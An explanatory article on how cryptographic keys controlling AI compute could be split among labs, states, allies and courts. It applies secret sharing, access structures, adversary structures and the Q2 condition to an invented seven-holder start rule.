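# Access structures and adversary structures for coalitions of AI compute keyholders

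## Splitting a compute key among several holders

Multiparty control of AI compute is a governance proposal under which large amounts of computing power ("compute") would run only after several parties had approved with cryptographic keys. A developer, a regulator, a foreign government and a court might each hold a key or a piece of one. The idea belongs to a wider literature that treats chips as the AI input governments can control most easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons: frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which outsiders can detect, count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

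Any such arrangement needs a rule for which combinations of keyholders can authorize the key's use, such as "any five of the seven" or "the lab, a regulator and a judge". Cryptographers have studied rules of this kind since 1979, and researchers in distributed computing have a parallel theory for groups of computers that must agree even though some of them send false messages. An access structure lists the combinations that may authorize, and an adversary structure lists the combinations that the designer assumes could be corrupt together. No published proposal for compute appears to use these tools, and nobody has tried applying the theorems to compute keys in practice.

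A *holder* is a person or institution that has one of the keys or shares needed to authorize compute, and a *coalition* is any set of holders acting together.

### What a compute key could control

A cryptographic key here means a secret number. The holder of a signing key can attach a digital signature to a message that nobody else can forge and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The holder of a decryption key can make scrambled data readable again. Either kind of key could control a developer's access to its compute.

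The most direct use of a split key is to start a training run. Sastry and colleagues suggest modifying the hardware and software of AI chips so that they begin processing a workload only once all the required parties have signed it. A key could also protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip and a second processor, which inspects everything going in and out. Such a device could encrypt weights before they leave it, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. In that design the devices hold the decryption keys, and splitting a key among institutions would be an extension of it.

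The remaining use is a compute license, a signed message that lets a chip or cluster run a stated workload or amount of work. If the license expires after a week or a month, the signers can stop the chip by not renewing it. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a "stop" command.

These uses differ in how easily holders can reverse their approval. After signing the start of a run, a coalition has no further control over it unless the chip requires another signature. A weekly license lets the coalition decide again every week, but a holder who stops responding may halt work that nobody objects to. Decryption is the hardest to reverse, because a later refusal cannot recover readable weights that someone has already copied.

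With signatures, each holder can have a complete key, and the chip enforces the rule by checking that enough valid signatures have arrived, so anyone who can alter the chip can alter the rule. With a decryption key cut into pieces, a coalition that has too few pieces cannot read the weights, whatever the chip does. In principle, the holders could also use secure multiparty computation to run the model jointly without ever assembling the key or the weights, but this is too slow to be practical for now. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, a state-of-the-art system takes roughly five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from LLaMA-7B, a small language model. Protected hardware slows a model down by less than 7 percent. The practical proposals therefore share control of the key and leave the computation to ordinary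 chips in some kind of secure enclosure.

### Who has proposed sharing it

Sastry and colleagues call multiparty control "future-oriented, speculative" and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. They describe a "start switch" for large training runs, with digital votes and vetoes divided among parties such as government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that several authorized people must release before a nuclear weapon can be used.

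The paper also discusses objections. Sharing control of the switch makes it harder for one reckless actor to impose risks on everyone, but it gives great power to each party with a veto. The paper cites cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked desirable progress. Voters also need to know something about the run they are voting on, and the details may be trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without disclosing anything else, might be part of the answer.

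A few months later, Belfield (2024), one of the paper's lead authors, returned to the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He places multiparty control inside a Secure Chips Agreement, a hypothetical treaty that would keep advanced chips from states outside it. Chips would start a frontier training run only after all parties had approved the workload, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. The purpose shifts slightly from scrutinising risky runs towards countering smuggling, because a diverted chip is useless to a buyer who cannot get the approvals.

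Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a blunter version in the essay *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would keep running only if it received three out of three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would serve every device, so the signers could not shut down one owner's hardware while keeping another's running. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

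Work on the enclosure described above contains the fullest discussion of which signatures should count. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses who should approve changes to the rules that the chips enforce. In its basic design, all approvers must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the current one, so that no single approver can gain leverage by threatening to let it expire.

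Requiring unanimous consent for a new restriction has a drawback, because the holder most tolerant of risk can block it. If unanimous consent is instead required to start the compute, the most cautious holder can refuse. A veto can therefore make a system stricter or laxer, depending on what the signatures permit.

The same report considers voting, with *k* of *n* votes needed, and warns that other states might collude against a major state that lacks enough votes to block them. It gives the number of votes needed to block as *n* − *k*, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1, because a state with *n* − *k* votes leaves the others with the *k* they need. If five of seven votes are required, a state needs three to block.

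Newer work has discussed the idea but not built it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions consensus among several parties as something hardware controls could make possible. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to deployed AI agents rather than training. The agents would work within a compute budget set by a signed license. The paper treats whoever controls the signing key as the governing authority and suggests, as one option, holding the key under a threshold scheme among stakeholder representatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms for feasibility. It gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative", and reports that no prototype existed. Its open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories,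 and what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

As of December 2026, no deployed system is known to make AI compute depend on a shared key, although the necessary cryptography exists. Blockchain users already rely widely on threshold signing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes this as a set number of parties producing a signature together without anyone ever reassembling the private key.

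### Threshold schemes

If every holder must take part, one lost key or one unresponsive official blocks every authorization. A *threshold rule* tolerates some missing holders by letting any *t* of the *n* holders authorize. In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published ways to split a secret into *n* pieces, called *shares*, so that any *t* of them recover the secret and fewer than *t* are useless.

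Shamir's method depends on a fact from school geometry. Two points fix a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that after each step one keeps only the remainder on division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. A dealer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and forms the line

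f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The dealer gives each holder the height at a different point:

- holder 1 receives f(1) = 10
- holder 2 receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- holder 3 receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Holders 1 and 2 can together compute the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. For holders 1 and 3, the slope is (5 − 10)/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which equals 1. Since −5 equals 6, the slope is 6 × 6 = 36, which again equals 3. The modulus must be prime so that this kind of division always works.

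From its own share, holder 2 knows only that the secret *s* and the slope *a* satisfy s + 2a = 2 (mod 11). A secret of 0 would require a slope of 1, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 6, and a secret of 7 would require a slope of 3. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, with every value equally likely. The share was therefore equally likely to be 2 whatever the secret was, so it gives holder 2 no reason to favour any value, however much computing power holder 2 has.

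The guarantee fails if the dealer excludes a slope of 0, because holder 2 could then rule out the secret 2. It also fails if the dealer uses whole numbers without a modulus. Holder 2's share would then be s + 2a, which is odd exactly when s is odd, so holder 2 would learn whether the secret is odd.

For a general threshold *t*, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree t − 1, s + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, whose value at 0 is the secret s. Any *t* points determine the polynomial, but with only t − 1 points, every possible secret still fits exactly one polynomial. A five-of-seven rule needs a polynomial of degree 4, and a real key needs a prime hundreds of bits long in place of 11. To recover the secret, the holders multiply each share by a number that depends only on which holders have met, then add the results. In the example with the line, the multipliers for holders 1 and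 2 are 2 and −1, so the sum is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

Blakley used geometry more directly. In the two-of-three case, the secret is one coordinate of a point in a plane, and each share is a line through that point. Any two of the lines cross at the point, but a single line leaves every value of the coordinate possible, provided the dealer avoids lines on which that coordinate is constant. For larger *t*, the shares are planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Shamir's shares are shorter, each the same size as the secret, and most later work builds on his scheme.

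Neither basic scheme provides everything a compute key would need. The dealer knows the secret from the start, and whoever combines the shares learns it at the end. Both schemes also assume that participants are honest. If holder 2 submits 3 instead of 2, the calculation gives 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, and nothing in the result shows that it is wrong.

### Seven holders and a start rule

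A threshold rule has a further limit, which better engineering cannot remove, and an example makes it visible. The example is invented; none of the proposals above contains it. Seven holders share control over the start of large training runs:

- L1 and L2, two offices of the AI lab
- S1 and S2, two state bodies
- A1 and A2, two allied governments
- C, a court

Under the *start rule*, compute may start if at least one lab keyholder (L), at least one state keyholder (S), and either the court (C) or both allies (A) approve. The rule therefore requires consent from outside the lab and the state, which the two allies can give together if the court is unavailable.

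A little notation shortens statements like this one. Braces list the members of a set, so the set of all holders is P = {L1, L2, S1, S2, A1, A2, C}. For a coalition X:

- C ∈ X means that C is a member of X, and |X| is the number of members.
- X ⊆ Y means that every member of X is also in Y. Every coalition satisfies X ⊆ P.
- X ∩ Y is the set of holders in both X and Y, and X ∪ Y is the set of holders in at least one of them.
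- P \ X is the set of holders outside X, and ∅ is the empty set.

In these terms, the start rule authorizes X when X ∩ {L1, L2} ≠ ∅, X ∩ {S1, S2} ≠ ∅, and either C ∈ X or {A1, A2} ⊆ X. A 5-of-7 rule authorizes X when |X| ≥ 5.

Five is the natural threshold to compare because it is the lowest that stops the four lab and state holders, {L1, L2, S1, S2}, from starting compute with no outside check. Even at this threshold, each of the two rules allows some coalitions that the other rejects.

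| Coalition | Size | Start rule | 5-of-7 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L1, S1, C} | 3 | may start | may not |
| {L1, S2, A1, A2} | 4 | may start | may not |
| {L1, L2, S1, S2} | 4 | may not | may not |
| {L1, L2, S1, S2, A1} | 5 | may not | may start |
| {L1, L2, A1, A2, C} | 5 | may not | may start |
| {S1, S2, A1, A2, C} | 5 | may not | may start |

The last row is the most troubling for a lab. The coalition {S1, S2, A1, A2, C} is P \ {L1, L2}, everyone except the lab, and it can start compute under 5-of-7 because the rule depends only on how many holders approve. Blocking would take three holders, and the lab has two. The row above shows the state in the same position.

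Of the 128 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, the start rule authorizes 45 and the 5-of-7 rule authorizes 29, but only 25 are authorized by both. Raising the threshold to six would exclude the four coalitions that only the 5-of-7 rule authorizes, since any six of these holders satisfy the start rule. But then any two absent holders could stop all compute, even if they were one lab office and one state body whose counterparts were ready to sign. No threshold can match the start rule, because it would have to be three or lower to let {L1, S1, C} start compute and at least six to prevent {S1, S2, A1, A2, C} from doing so.

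## Access structures: which coalitions may authorize

Since no threshold reproduces the start rule, its designers need another way to state it. The most literal is to list all 45 coalitions that may start compute. Cryptographers call such a list an access structure, provided that it meets one condition. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, define an *access structure* on a set of holders P as a collection Γ (capital gamma) of coalitions such that

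if X ∈ Γ and X ⊆ Y ⊆ P, then Y ∈ Γ.

Γ is the set of authorized coalitions. It must be *monotone*, meaning that adding members to an authorized coalition never makes it unauthorized. Applebaum (2020) also states the equivalent condition in *Secret Sharing for General Access Structures*, that removing members from an unauthorized coalition never makes it authorized. In *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing*, Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb add that Γ must not contain the empty coalition. If it did, monotonicity would authorize every other coalition too, and no keyholder's approval would be needed.

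An authorized coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would leave it unauthorized. The start rule has eight minimal coalitions:

- with the court: {L1, S1, C}, {L1, S2, C}, {L2, S1, C}, {L2, S2, C}
- with both allies: {L1, S1, A1, A2}, {L1, S2, A1, A2}, {L2, S1, A1, A2}, {L2, S2, A1, A2}

The coalition {L1, L2, S1, C} is authorized but not minimal, because it would still be authorized if either lab office left. By monotonicity, a coalition is authorized exactly when it contains a minimal authorized coalition, so the eight minimal coalitions determine the other 37 authorized ones.

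A formula is shorter still:

(L1 or L2) and (S1 or S2) and (C or (A1 and A2)).

Each name stands for "this holder approves". Choosing one option from each bracket gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which are the minimal coalitions. Benaloh and Leichter use the fact that every access structure has a formula made only of "and" and "or", with no "not". Joining the minimal coalitions with "or" always gives such a formula, but for the start rule it contains 28 mentions of holders, while the bracketed formula mentions each of the seven holders once. Their method of dividing a key gives a holder one share for each mention, so the bracketed formula requires 7 shares instead of 28.

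The minimal coalitions also show which holders have no power. Beimel and colleagues call a holder redundant if no minimal coalition contains it. If a draft agreement lets compute start with "one lab and one state signature, or one lab, one state and the court's signature", the court is redundant even though the text names it, because its signature never changes the outcome. Under the start rule, every holder belongs to at least one minimal coalition, so none is redundant.

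### Objections and silence

Monotonicity excludes some arrangements that a lawyer would find natural. Courts often act by objecting, so an agreement might let one lab office and one state body start compute unless the court objects. Then {L1, S1} is authorized, but adding an objecting court to the coalition removes the authorization.

No division of a key can enforce that rule. If L1 and S1 hold enough between them to produce the key, they can still produce it when the court joins them, whether or not the court contributes its share. Benaloh and Leichter find it hard to imagine a meaningful secret-sharing scheme without monotonicity. Cryptographers have designed schemes in which a large enough minority can forbid the rest from recovering a key, but the veto works only if the objections reach whatever combines the shares. Approvers who can pool their shares in private will leave the objectors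 out.

A chip that checks signatures could, in principle, start after 72 hours unless it received a signed objection. But the chip's owner could block the objection, just as they could block a remote "stop" command.

The way round is to turn the objection into a missing approval. The rule becomes

(L1 or L2) and (S1 or S2) and C,

and the court objects by not signing. This is monotone, but the default has changed. Under the original wording, a silent court let the run go ahead. Now silence stops it, and a court that is closed for a holiday has the same effect as one that has ruled against the run.

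The court could restore the old default internally by having its registry sign automatically 72 hours after receiving notice of a run, unless a judge had entered an objection. The chip would check only whether a signature had arrived, so the rule for the seven holders would stay monotone. The exception for objections would be part of the court's own procedure, and everyone else would have to trust the registry's clock and staff.

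### Weights, levels and compartments

For seven holders, there are only seven threshold rules, from 1-of-7 to 7-of-7, but 2,414,682,040,998 monotone rules, or about 2.4 trillion. These counts of monotone rules are called Dedekind numbers, after Richard Dedekind, who defined them in 1897. The total includes two useless rules, one that authorizes nobody and one that authorizes every coalition, even the empty one. It also counts two rules separately when they differ only in which holder plays which part. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven holders to seven parts, so treating such rules as the same still leaves at least 479 million.

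Hardly any of these rules would make sense as a treaty clause. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, observes that the well-known families of rules are special only because they can be described concisely. According to *Natural Generalizations of Threshold Secret Sharing* (2011), work on ideal schemes with hierarchical properties began with Kothari, Simmons introduced the multilevel and compartmented families, and Brickell found a general algebraic method for building schemes for rules that go beyond thresholds.

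The smallest change to a threshold rule is to let some holders count for more. In a *weighted threshold rule*, each holder i has a weight w(i), and a coalition is authorized when its total weight reaches a threshold T. Shamir suggested this in his 1979 paper, by giving more senior people more shares. Suppose the court has weight 3, the other six holders have weight 1 each, and T is 6. The court and any three others can then authorize compute, but without the court, all six others must agree.

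*Hierarchical rules* sort the holders into levels. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a bank vault that two vice presidents or three senior tellers can open. Simmons points out that it would be absurd if one vice president and two tellers could not open it, so a member of a higher level must also count as a member of the lower ones. With two levels, a coalition X is authorized if it has at least k₀ members from the top level or at least k₁ members in all, where k₁ is larger than k₀. For example, a pause order for compute might require either both state bodies or any four of the seven holders.

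Under that kind of rule, enough junior holders can always authorize without the senior ones. Tassa's *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* studies the stricter kind, which replaces "or" with "and". His example is a bank transfer that needs signatures from three employees, at least one of them a department manager. For compute, a weekly license might need four holders, including at least one state body. The five holders outside the state could not renew it by themselves, even if they all agreed.

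Under *compartmented rules*, no group can stand in for another. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of a treaty under which an action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. No number of Russians can authorize the action without two Americans. The same approach fixes the worst defect of the 5-of-7 rule. If the five must include at least one lab office and at least one state body, the rule loses only the two coalitions that leave out the lab or the state and keeps the other 27.

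The start rule has a lab group, a state group and an outside group, but it is not fully compartmented, because in the outside group the court counts for as much as both allies together. If a rule requires a fixed number of members from every compartment, all its minimal coalitions are the same size, whereas those of the start rule have either three or four members. Simmons imagined a similar substitution, in which a president arranges for any two of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to act in the president's place, although no two of them equal a president in authority.

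More exactly, the start rule is a composite access structure, which *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (2012) defines by an outer rule over several groups, each with its own rule. Here the outer rule requires all three groups to approve. The lab and state groups each need one signature out of two. The outside group needs signatures with a total weight of at least 2, where the court has weight 2 and each ally has weight 1. Negotiators could settle each part separately, and a later change to the outside group would not affect the lab's or the state's internal rules.

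The members of a group need not be interchangeable. In *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, Tassa and Dyn (2009) call a rule multipartite if it treats all members of the same compartment alike. The start rule needs four compartments, {L1, L2}, {S1, S2}, {A1, A2} and {C}, because swapping the court with an ally would change which coalitions are authorized.

### Why no weights give the start rule

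No single set of weights can express the whole start rule, although one part of it is a weighted rule and negotiators would find a table of votes easier to discuss than a formula. The proof requires only one exchange of members.

Suppose that there were weights and a threshold T. The coalitions {L1, S1, C} and {L2, S2, C} are both authorized, so each weighs at least T, and together they weigh at least 2T. Now let S1 and L2 change places. The coalitions become

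{L1, L2, C} and {S1, S2, C}.

Neither is authorized, since one has no state body and the other has no lab office. Each therefore weighs less than T, and together they weigh less than 2T. But the exchange only moved holders around, so the combined weight is unchanged. This contradiction shows that no suitable weights exist.

Four holders are enough to produce the same difficulty. Benaloh and Leichter consider a rule under which either of two fixed pairs may authorize. In a compute agreement, these might be a lab and its regulator in one country and a lab and its regulator in another. Each pair must weigh at least T, so its heavier member must weigh at least T/2. Together, the two heavier members weigh at least T and could authorize compute, even though they come from different pairs.

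Both proofs depend on whether one holder can replace another. In a weighted rule, the heavier of any two holders can always replace the lighter. Under the start rule, L2 cannot replace S1 in {L1, S1, C}, and S1 cannot replace L2 in {L2, S2, C}, so the rule is not weighted. It is also not hierarchical in either Simmons's or Tassa's sense, because in those rules too, one of any two holders can always replace the other.

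Researchers in voting theory, who call access structures "simple games" and authorized coalitions "winning", have turned the exchange into a general test. A rule is *trade robust* if no redistribution of members among winning coalitions can make all of them losing. The trade may involve any number of coalitions, with repeats, as long as each holder appears as often afterwards as before. *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (2009) gives the theorem, which Taylor and Zwicker proved in 1992: a rule has a weighted form exactly when it is trade robust. A single trade that makes all the coalitions losing is therefore enough to prove that no weights exist. The theorem also shows that for *n* holders it is enough to check trades among at most 2^(2ⁿ) coalitions, but for seven holders that is still 2¹²⁸. It is more practical to look for the weights directly by solving 128 inequalities, one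 for each coalition.

The same work uses the smallest number of coalitions in a bad trade to measure how far a rule is from being weighted. The start rule fails with two coalitions, which is the minimum because a trade needs at least two. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) uses another two-coalition trade to show that a seven-voter rule is not weighted. The winning coalitions {2, 3, 6} and {3, 4, 7} both become losing when they swap voters 6 and 7.

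Checking only one-for-one exchanges misses some rules that have no weights. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) distinguishes trade robustness from *swap robustness*, which considers only two coalitions exchanging one member each. The weekly license rule, any four holders including a state body, is swap robust because a state body can always replace anyone else, but it has no weights either. If the authorized coalition {S1, L1, L2, A1} gives S1 to the authorized coalition {S2, L1, A2, C} in return for A2 and C, the results are {L1, L2, A1, A2, C}, which has no state body, and {S1, S2, L1}, which has only three members.

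Negotiators can still implement the start rule with weights if they accept three separate tallies instead of one. The rule requires at least one vote from the lab offices, one from the state bodies, and two from the outside holders, where the court has two votes and each ally has one.

### Blocking coalitions

An access structure also determines who can prevent compute from starting. A coalition X is *blocking* if the set P \ X of all other keyholders is unauthorized. By monotonicity, every authorized coalition then includes at least one member of X. If an authorized coalition had no member in X, it would lie within P \ X, and P \ X would be authorized too.

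The blocking coalitions form an access structure of their own, the *dual*, which Tassa writes as

Γ* = {X : P \ X ∉ Γ}.

To find it from a formula, one exchanges "and" with "or" throughout. The start rule becomes

(L1 and L2) or (S1 and S2) or (C and (A1 or A2)).

The exchange works because a condition joined by "and" fails when any one part fails, while a condition joined by "or" fails only when every part does. Compute cannot start if both lab offices refuse, if both state bodies refuse, or if the outside check fails because the court and at least one ally refuse. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore {L1, L2}, {S1, S2}, {C, A1} and {C, A2}. The two allies together cannot block, because the court can still approve.

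The dual of a *t*-of-*n* rule is an (*n* − *t* + 1)-of-*n* rule, and the dual of a weighted rule is also weighted. In the earlier example, where the court has three of the nine votes and six are needed, a coalition can block if it has at least four votes. Tassa notes that his hierarchical rules and Simmons's are duals of each other. The weekly license rule, which requires four holders, including at least one of the two state bodies, is blocked exactly when both state bodies refuse or any four holders do. The same coalitions could issue the pause order, so an agreement containing both rules would give the same people the power to refuse a renewal and the power to pause.

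Designers usually want compute to be hard to start improperly and hard to block without good reason, but by the definition of the dual, making it harder to block makes it easier to start. Suppose they worry about {C, A1}, since one court and one allied government could stop every large run. To take this pair off the blocking list, they must authorize everyone else, {L1, L2, S1, S2, A2}. The lab and the state could then start a run with only A2's consent. Likewise, to stop the lab from blocking, designers must let the other five holders start compute without it. Each coalition they authorize removes exactly one from the blocking list, so with seven holders the two lists always total 128 coalitions.

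| Rule | Authorized coalitions | Blocking coalitions | Size of smallest authorized | Size of smallest blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 127 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4-of-7 | 64 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Start rule | 45 | 83 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 29 | 99 | 5 | 3 |
| 7-of-7 | 1 | 127 | 7 | 1 |

The sizes follow no such law. Compared with 5-of-7, the start rule lets some smaller coalitions start compute and others block it. Only four of the 35 possible trios can start compute, and only four of the 21 possible pairs can block it.

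An attacker who wants to stop compute will look for the smallest blocking coalition. Simmons describes a "decapitation" attack, in which an enemy destroys a headquarters before it can pass on the codes its subordinates need. His answer was multilevel rules, which let a larger number of junior officers act without their superiors. The allies serve the same purpose in the start rule. Disabling the court alone does not stop compute, but disabling the court and one ally does.

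The condition "C or (A1 and A2)" lets the two allies sign in place of the court when the court is unavailable. It also lets them sign when the court has considered the run and refused, because the court's signature is missing in both cases. A lab that the court refuses can therefore take the same request to the allies. As a result, the coalition {L1, S1, C} can start compute but cannot block it, because {L2, S2, A1, A2} can start compute without any of its members.

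## Adversary structures: which coalitions are assumed corrupt

The start rule lets {L1, S1, C} start compute. Whether that is wise depends on how likely a lab office, a state body and the court are to conspire. An access structure doesn't record this, so its designers also need a list of the groups of holders they think could be corrupt at the same time.

Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer, cryptographers at ETH Zurich, introduced such a list in 1997 and published the full theory in 2000 as *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*. An *adversary structure* is a collection Z of coalitions such that

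if X ∈ Z and Y ⊆ X, then Y ∈ Z.

Every subset of a coalition in the adversary structure Z is also in Z, whereas an access structure contains every superset of its coalitions. If four keyholders might be colluding, Z must therefore also allow for only three of them colluding. The adversary controls only the members of one coalition in Z. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1999), in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, add that the honest parties do not know beforehand which coalition this is, and typically still do not know after the computation ends.

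The largest coalitions in Z determine all the others. Cryptographers call them the basis of Z. In distributed computing, where the same idea arose independently, each of them is a *fail-prone set*, as Cachin and Tackmann (2019) explain in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*. The running example has three:

- F1 = {L1, L2, S1, S2}: the lab and the state collude
- F2 = {S1, S2, C}: the executive controls both state bodies and the court
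- F3 = {A1, A2}: the two allies collude

With all their subsets, these make 23 coalitions, including the empty one for the case where nobody is corrupt. Real designers would have to justify their list, but here it is given. The pair {L1, A1} is not on it, so the designers are assuming that a lab office and an ally will never be corrupt together, although either could be corrupt without the other.

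### Beliefs and permissions

An adversary structure states a belief about which coalitions might be corrupt, whereas an access structure grants permissions, which negotiators can change by redrafting a clause. Redrafting Z does not change whether the keyholders are honest. If L1 and A1 conspire when Z assumes they will not, every guarantee that the designers derived from Z lapses.

The start rule refuses 83 of the 128 coalitions, but only 23 of those are in Z. The other 60 are neither authorized nor suspected. One of them is {L1, L2, C}. The designers do not expect the lab and the court to conspire, but they still want a state body to approve.

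*Strongly Multiplicative and 3-Multiplicative Linear Secret Sharing Schemes* (2008) introduces the adversary structure as the sets of players who may be corrupt, then takes the access structure to be every other set. Smith (1998), in *Quantum secret sharing for general access structures*, also treats the two as complements. This can be confusing, but it is a reasonable shortcut for secret sharing, because a coalition that learns nothing from its shares can be corrupt without endangering the secret. Applying the shortcut to the start rule would mean treating all 83 refused coalitions as possibly corrupt, even {L1, L2, A1, A2, C}, which is everyone except the state.

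In *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, Smith and Stiglic use the more careful term "rejects". A rule rejects an adversary structure if it authorizes none of the coalitions in it, and it may refuse others as well. *Two-Stage Secret Sharing* (2026) also uses two families, the qualified sets and the forbidden sets, but both describe what a coalition can learn from its shares, not who is likely to be corrupt. A coalition in neither family learns something about the secret but cannot recover it.

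### Safety and availability

Once the designers have both lists, they can make two demands of a rule. *Safety* means that no fail-prone set is authorized:

F ∉ Γ for every fail-prone set F.

By monotonicity, no smaller corrupt coalition is authorized either. *Availability* means that the holders outside any fail-prone set can authorize without it:

P \ F ∈ Γ for every fail-prone set F.

No fail-prone set is blocking. Safety here means only that corrupt holders cannot start compute by themselves. A run that honest holders approve may still be dangerous.

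The start rule meets the first demand and fails the second:

| Fail-prone set | Can it start compute? | Holders outside it | Can they start compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, lab and state | no, it lacks the court and the allies | {A1, A2, C} | no, they lack the lab and the state |
| F2, state and court | no, it lacks the lab | {L1, L2, A1, A2} | no, they lack the state |
| F3, allies | no, it lacks the lab and the state | {L1, L2, S1, S2, C} | yes |

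F1 and F2 can both block, because each contains both state bodies.

No threshold rule does better. F1 has four members, so the threshold must be at least five to be safe against it, but at most three to be available, because only three other holders remain.

The harm from a lack of availability depends on what the key controls. The designers may want the state to be able to block exceptionally large training runs, but not the renewal of weekly licenses for chips that many people rely on.

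### The Q2 condition

For some lists of fail-prone sets, no rule can be both safe and available. Suppose that a rule is both, and that two fail-prone sets F and F′ together contain every holder. Then:

1. Everyone outside F belongs to F′, so P \ F ⊆ F′.
2. By availability, P \ F is authorized.
3. By monotonicity, F′ is authorized too.
4. By safety, F′ is not authorized, which contradicts step 3.

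A safe and available rule is therefore possible only if

F ∪ F′ ≠ P for all fail-prone sets F and F′.

Hirt and Maurer's *Q2* condition requires that no two fail-prone sets together contain every keyholder. The two sets may be the same, so Q2 also excludes a single fail-prone set that contains every keyholder.

Q2 is also sufficient for a safe and available rule to exist. One such rule lets a coalition start compute whenever it includes every holder outside some fail-prone set. This rule is monotone, and it is available by construction. If it authorized a fail-prone set F′, then F′ would contain P \ F for some fail-prone set F, so F and F′ would together contain every holder. Q2 excludes this case, so the rule is safe.

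In the example, each pair of fail-prone sets leaves somebody out:

- F1 ∪ F2 leaves out A1 and A2
- F1 ∪ F3 leaves out C
- F2 ∪ F3 leaves out L1 and L2

Q2 holds, so the designers can have a rule that is both safe and available.

If the designers assume that any coalition of up to *f* holders may be corrupt, Q2 becomes 2f < n. For seven holders, *f* can be at most three, so a threshold cannot cover F1, which has four members. Hirt's thesis *Multi-party computation* (2001) describes how a design can tolerate some collusions larger than the threshold if it does not tolerate others of threshold size. Here the designers leave out {A1, A2, C}, the three holders outside F1. If they came to suspect that the allies and the court might conspire, Q2 would fail and they would have to drop either safety or availability. Q2 does not allow a coalition and its complement to both be in Z, so a list for seven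 holders can contain at most 64 of the 128 coalitions.

Fail-prone sets can be far larger than F1. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026), which concerns agreement among computers, gives an example in which 11 of 14 parties may be corrupt at once. The adversary picks one of seven trios and corrupts everyone outside it. Any two trios share a member, who is outside both corresponding fail-prone sets, so Q2 holds. If every coalition up to a certain size were fail-prone instead, Q2 would allow at most six corrupt parties.

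### The price of availability

For the seven holders, the construction above gives a rule with three minimal coalitions:

- {A1, A2, C}, everyone outside F1
- {L1, L2, A1, A2}, everyone outside F2
- {L1, L2, S1, S2, C}, everyone outside F3

The first is the hardest to accept, because it would let two foreign governments and a court start compute without approval from the lab or the state. No construction can avoid this, since availability against F1 means that the holders outside F1 can act alone. The lab's staff might still decline to operate the data centre, but the key arrangement would no longer prevent the compute from running. Both the lab and the state might well refuse to sign such an agreement.

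The rule is also inconvenient when nobody is corrupt. One lab office, one state body and the court can no longer start a run by themselves. Twelve of the 21 pairs can block a run, compared with four under the start rule. L1 and A1 are one such pair, since each of the three minimal coalitions includes at least one of them. Availability gives no protection against this pair because the designers left it out of Z.

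The designers can avoid much of this second drawback by keeping the start rule and adding only the coalitions it lacks. Compute may then start if the start rule is satisfied, if A1, A2 and C all approve, or if L1, L2, A1 and A2 all approve. No fail-prone set meets any of these conditions, so the combined rule is still safe.

| Rule | Authorized coalitions | Fail-prone sets that can block | Pairs that can block |
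|---|---|---|---|
| Start rule | 45 | F1 and F2 | 4 |
| Rule with the three minimal coalitions | 23 | none | 12 |
| Combined rule | 53 | none | 2 |

Under the combined rule, the only pairs that can block are the court and either ally. But {A1, A2, C} can still start compute, as it can under every rule available against F1.

### Leaking, refusing and lying

So far, "corrupt" has covered three kinds of behaviour, which cryptographers name separately. A *leaking* holder (passive corruption) follows the procedure, but the adversary sees everything it has, as when an intruder has copied a state body's server. A *refusing* holder (fail-corruption) stops responding but keeps its secrets. A *lying* holder (active corruption) is fully under the adversary's control, so it can send false shares or messages as well as leak or refuse.

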